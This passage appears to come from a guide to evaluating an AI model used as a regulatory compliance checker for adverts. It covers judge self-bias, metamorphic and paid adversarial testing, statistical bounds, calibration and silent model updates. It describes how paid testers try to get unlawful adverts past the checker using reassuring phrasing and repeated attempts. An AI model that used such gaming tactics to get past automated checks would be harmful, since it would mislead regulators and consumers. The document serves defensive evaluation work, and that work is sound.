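A test is less reliable when the same model writes the cases, plays the dishonest submitter and judges the results, though this is the cheapest way to build one. If the model misinterprets the Consumer Duty, the same error will appear in its case labels and its judgments, which inflates its measured accuracy. As a submitter, it may also miss tricks that a person or another model would try.

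A model may also rate its own writing too highly. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,245 profiles from 24 occupations. Models judging job applications favoured those written by their own model family, regardless of quality, with a measured bias of 67% to 82%. This could make a checker look worse on model-written adverts than on real ones. Since shared misunderstandings have the opposite effect, the operator can't simply adjust the final score.

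Real past submissions avoid much of this problem. Where the operator needs invented ones, people or models from other families should write them, and experts should label them. *Statement 26* of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard for government AI requires agencies to give testers and developers some independence from each other and to keep formal test data separate from development data. Separate test data matters for prompts too, because an operator who edits the prompt after each test run is fitting it to those items. The final test set should therefore stay unused until the editing is finished.

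Keeping the final test set secret also protects it from the model's supplier. NIST, the US standards agency, has launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### Four kinds of test submission

The operator should report false approvals and false rejections separately for each rule. On the gamed promotions in Principle-Bench, the main judge did well under one standard and badly under the other, so its combined accuracy of about 57% doesn't reflect its performance under either.

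| Test set | What the testers do | What a good checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Collect past submissions, lawful and unlawful | Makes few errors of either kind |
| Paraphrased | Reword each item without changing its facts or legal status | Keeps the same verdict |
| Changed rule | Remove, replace or amend the rule the checker receives | Changes its verdict when the right answer changes |
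| Paid testers | Try to get unlawful content approved, for money | Approves very little of it |

Testing with the paraphrased and changed-rule sets is a form of what *Statement 26* calls *metamorphic testing*, where the tester specifies in advance how the output should change when the input changes.

A paraphrase should avoid phrases from the checker's instructions. Sarkar used a script to ensure that each rewrite shared at most five meaningful words with any example phrase in the judge's prompt. The operator should also reorder any checklist in the prompt. In Dussert's tests of four small models, changing the order of the questions cut agreement with the expected answers by up to 25 percentage points, though larger models may be less sensitive to order.

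Sadhu and colleagues found that a checker can be accurate while largely ignoring the rule it was given, so the changed-rule set is necessary. If the checker also consults a database, some of the database entries used in the test should be missing or out of date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* notes that a test that used a correct record and gave credit for reporting any problem would have revealed none of the failures the paper found.

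Paid testers are the closest substitute for adaptive submitters. Each tester gets a brief with the facts of an invented firm, such as a lender with half its loans secured on property, and has to get an advert approved. The tester earns a fee only if the advert passes and experts who know the facts judge it unlawful. If approval alone earned the fee, the easiest way to get paid would be to write an honest advert. Testers should get the same feedback and number of attempts as real firms, and be free to use language models. Evaluators should report the share of briefs that led to the approval of an unlawful advert, because the share of drafts would hide the effect of repeated attempts.

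Some testers should also receive briefs from lawful firms. This measures how often honest submitters still fail after revising and stops the experts from assuming that every advert from a paid tester is unlawful.

### How many test items are enough

Even if a checker approves none of the unlawful items in a test, its false approval rate may not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false approvals among *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

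*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a checker approves none of 300 unlawful items, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false approval rate is about 1%. If it approves none of 28, the number of gamed promotions in Principle-Bench, the bound is about 10%. One false approval in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and the operator would need a total of 473 items with only that one false approval to bring it back to 1%.

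These numbers apply to each rule separately, so testing a checker on ten rules could require 3,000 unlawful items. Finding them takes a lot of reviewing when breaches are rare. At the 4% base rate in the ASA's alcohol trial, an agency would have to review about 7,500 ads to find 300 unlawful ones. Past refusals are easier to collect, but they include only breaches that the old process caught, and the ones it missed may be harder to detect. It makes sense to spend most of the testing budget on the rules whose breach does the most harm.

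The items must also be independent. Suppose testers write ten drafts from each of 30 briefs, and outcomes for drafts of the same brief have a correlation of 0.3. The 300 drafts then provide about as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 81, independent items. If the checker makes no false approvals, the upper bound on its false approval rate is therefore nearer 4% than 1%.

The calculation assumes that future submissions and tested ones are random draws from the same population. Submitters who adapt to get past the checker deliberately break that assumption. A result of no false approvals in 300 ordinary adverts is therefore no evidence about how the checker handles adverts full of reassuring phrases, and testing more ordinary adverts wouldn't change that. The bound from paid testers likewise holds only for people with their skill, tools and time, and a fraudster with more to gain may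 try harder.

The bound also applies only to the model tested. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 70 times in a row in the spacecraft test, which put the upper bound on its success rate on those cases at 4.19%. A month later, the model under that name failed only one of all 68 cases.

### Does 90% confidence mean 90% right?

If a checker is *calibrated*, about 90% of its verdicts at 90% confidence are right. To measure this, the tester groups verdicts by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error:

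ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where *n*ₖ is the number of verdicts in group *k* and *N* is the total.

The main judge in Principle-Bench had a raw error of 0.22 to 0.27 because its confidence levels clustered at the extremes. Sarkar corrected this with *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to convert raw scores into probabilities. This cut the error to 0.04 for "fair, clear and not misleading" and 0.10 for the Consumer Duty, but these figures come from only about 40 test promotions per standard.

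The judge's scores also separated compliant from non-compliant promotions better than its verdicts did. On ordinary Consumer Duty promotions, the judge gave a compliant promotion a higher score than a non-compliant one in 98% of possible pairs, but only 74% of its verdicts were right. Much of the error therefore came from the cut-off between approval and rejection, which an operator can move.

Sarkar reports the corrected calibration only for ordinary promotions, so an operator should also measure it on the paid testers' submissions. Sarkar recommends that anyone using such a judge publish its calibration and its failure rate on gamed submissions for each standard, alongside its accuracy.

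### A model that changes under the same name

A checker that passes once should be tested again later, because the supplier can change the model without telling the operator. Simpson and colleagues repeated their tests with the same prompts after about six weeks.

| Model and test | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
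| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| GPT-5.3, nested exceptions in construction insurance | 7 of 11 | Withdrawn by OpenAI |

Differences of two cases could be ordinary variation between runs. The change in Opus 4.6 is much harder to explain that way, because in March it had failed the same seven cases in every run. Given such shifts, an accuracy figure should be reported with the date of the test. Simpson and colleagues go too far when they argue that these shifts are incompatible with the verification that laws like the EU AI Act require, since an operator can detect changes and respond to them.

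The operator should use a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. The operator should store the model's name and version, the full prompt, the rule text, the settings and the raw output with every verdict. Otherwise, it can't tell later which approvals a faulty version produced. The Australian standard requires a test to confirm that system logs record each relevant change, who made it, when, and in which version, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27*.

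Running a small set of secret items every week can reveal unannounced changes. If 200 such items normally produce an average of two changed verdicts per run, seven or more would occur by chance in about one run in 220, or once in four years, and should trigger the full test. Any change to the prompt, the rule or the surrounding software should also trigger it, even one that looks like an improvement, as the rewritten prompt in the spacecraft test did.

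The operator also needs random audits of live approvals, because the weekly items won't show whether submitters have found a new trick. Audits also deter cheating, but they measure the false approval rate poorly. In the earlier example with 10,000 submissions and a 5% base rate, suppose an audit of 300 approvals finds no breaches. The share of approvals that are unlawful is then probably below 1%, but because lawful submissions make up most approvals, the checker could still be approving about 18% of the unlawful ones. Audits are better for spotting a rise in unlawful approvals over time, and each new trick they uncover should go into the next round of tests.

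### How official guidance compares

Official guidance supports much of this plan, but it leaves the most important part, testing against people who want to pass, mostly optional. In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued binding requirements for federal agencies and gave them a year to comply. The requirements cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. In the UK, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a voluntary framework for testers across government.

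| Guidance | What it shares with this plan | How it treats attempts to fool the system |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft, for drug companies | Independent test data, error counts with confidence intervals, tests of the person and model together | Leaves cybersecurity out of scope |
| OMB, for US agencies | Testing before launch, an independent reviewer, monitoring for changes, human review of appeals | Requires monitoring of security |
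| Boban, for UK public bodies | Retesting whenever the model changes, a formal recommendation on whether to launch | Includes a module on attacks and manipulation |
| Digital Transformation Agency, for Australian agencies | Independent testers, repeated runs, metamorphic tests | Recommends adversarial testing but doesn't require it |

The Australian recommendation comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, which requires tests with incorrect or harmful inputs but makes deliberate attacks optional. Its adversarial tests try to break security and privacy measures, but a misleading advert can win approval without breaking either. A best-practice document from an international network on AI evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover adversarial testing, how to build a test, or how to interpret its results.

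OMB's rules require agencies to test an AI system even when they have no access to the model itself. An agency can send its own queries to the service, or give test data to the supplier and get the results back. Sending queries is better for a compliance checker, because a supplier that has seen the test items could tune the model to them.

These documents leave sample sizes and acceptable error rates to the people running the test. That is reasonable for guidance that covers everything from chatbots to medical devices, but an agency could follow it and launch a checker after testing it on only 28 unlawful items. More specific help may come from a draft that NIST published in August 2026, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations that build their own AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

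### A worked test report

In this invented example, a regulator tests a checker on two requirements for lending adverts: they must carry the prescribed risk warning, and they must not be misleading. Before the test, the regulator decided that the 95% upper bound on the false approval rate must not exceed 10% for any kind of advert, and that the 95% upper bound on the false rejection rate must not exceed 15%. The results apply to one recorded version of the model, prompt and rules.

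Three experts with access to each firm's records labelled the adverts. All three agreed on 98% of the labels for the warning and 74% of those for "not misleading", and a majority vote decided the rest. Each paid tester had three attempts per brief and saw the checker's reasons, as real firms would.

| | Risk warning: errors | Upper bound | Not misleading: errors | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
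| Ordinary unlawful adverts approved | 0 of 300 | 1% | 9 of 300 | 5% |
| The same adverts, reworded, approved | 1 of 300 | 2% | 15 of 300 | 8% |
| Paid testers' briefs with an unlawful approval | 2 of 100 | 6% | 38 of 100 | 47% |
| Lawful adverts refused | 12 of 400 | 5% | 44 of 400 | 14% |

To test whether the checker used the supplied rule, the regulator changed the wording of the warning that the rule required. The checker changed its verdict on 49 of 50 adverts that complied with only one of the two versions. The regulator also changed the "not misleading" rule by adding a requirement to state what share of loans is secured. The checker changed its verdict on 41 of the 50 adverts that this made unlawful.

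After correction, the checker's confidence was off by an average of 6 percentage points on ordinary adverts, but 35 on adverts from paid testers. The regulator therefore can't rely on low confidence to identify gamed adverts for review.

The experts also examined why 38 briefs had produced misleading adverts that passed. In 29 cases, the advert made a false factual claim that nothing else in its text contradicted. In the other nine, the checker had misread the text.

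The regulator decides to let the checker rule on the risk warning, with appeals to a person, but not approve adverts as "not misleading". Even if requiring firms to file loan records exposed all 29 false claims, nine unlawful approvals in 100 briefs would remain, giving an upper bound of 15%, above the 10% limit. For now, a member of staff will use the loan records to decide whether each advert misleads, and will form a view before seeing the checker's concerns. The regulator will test that arrangement on 100 new briefs before relying on it.
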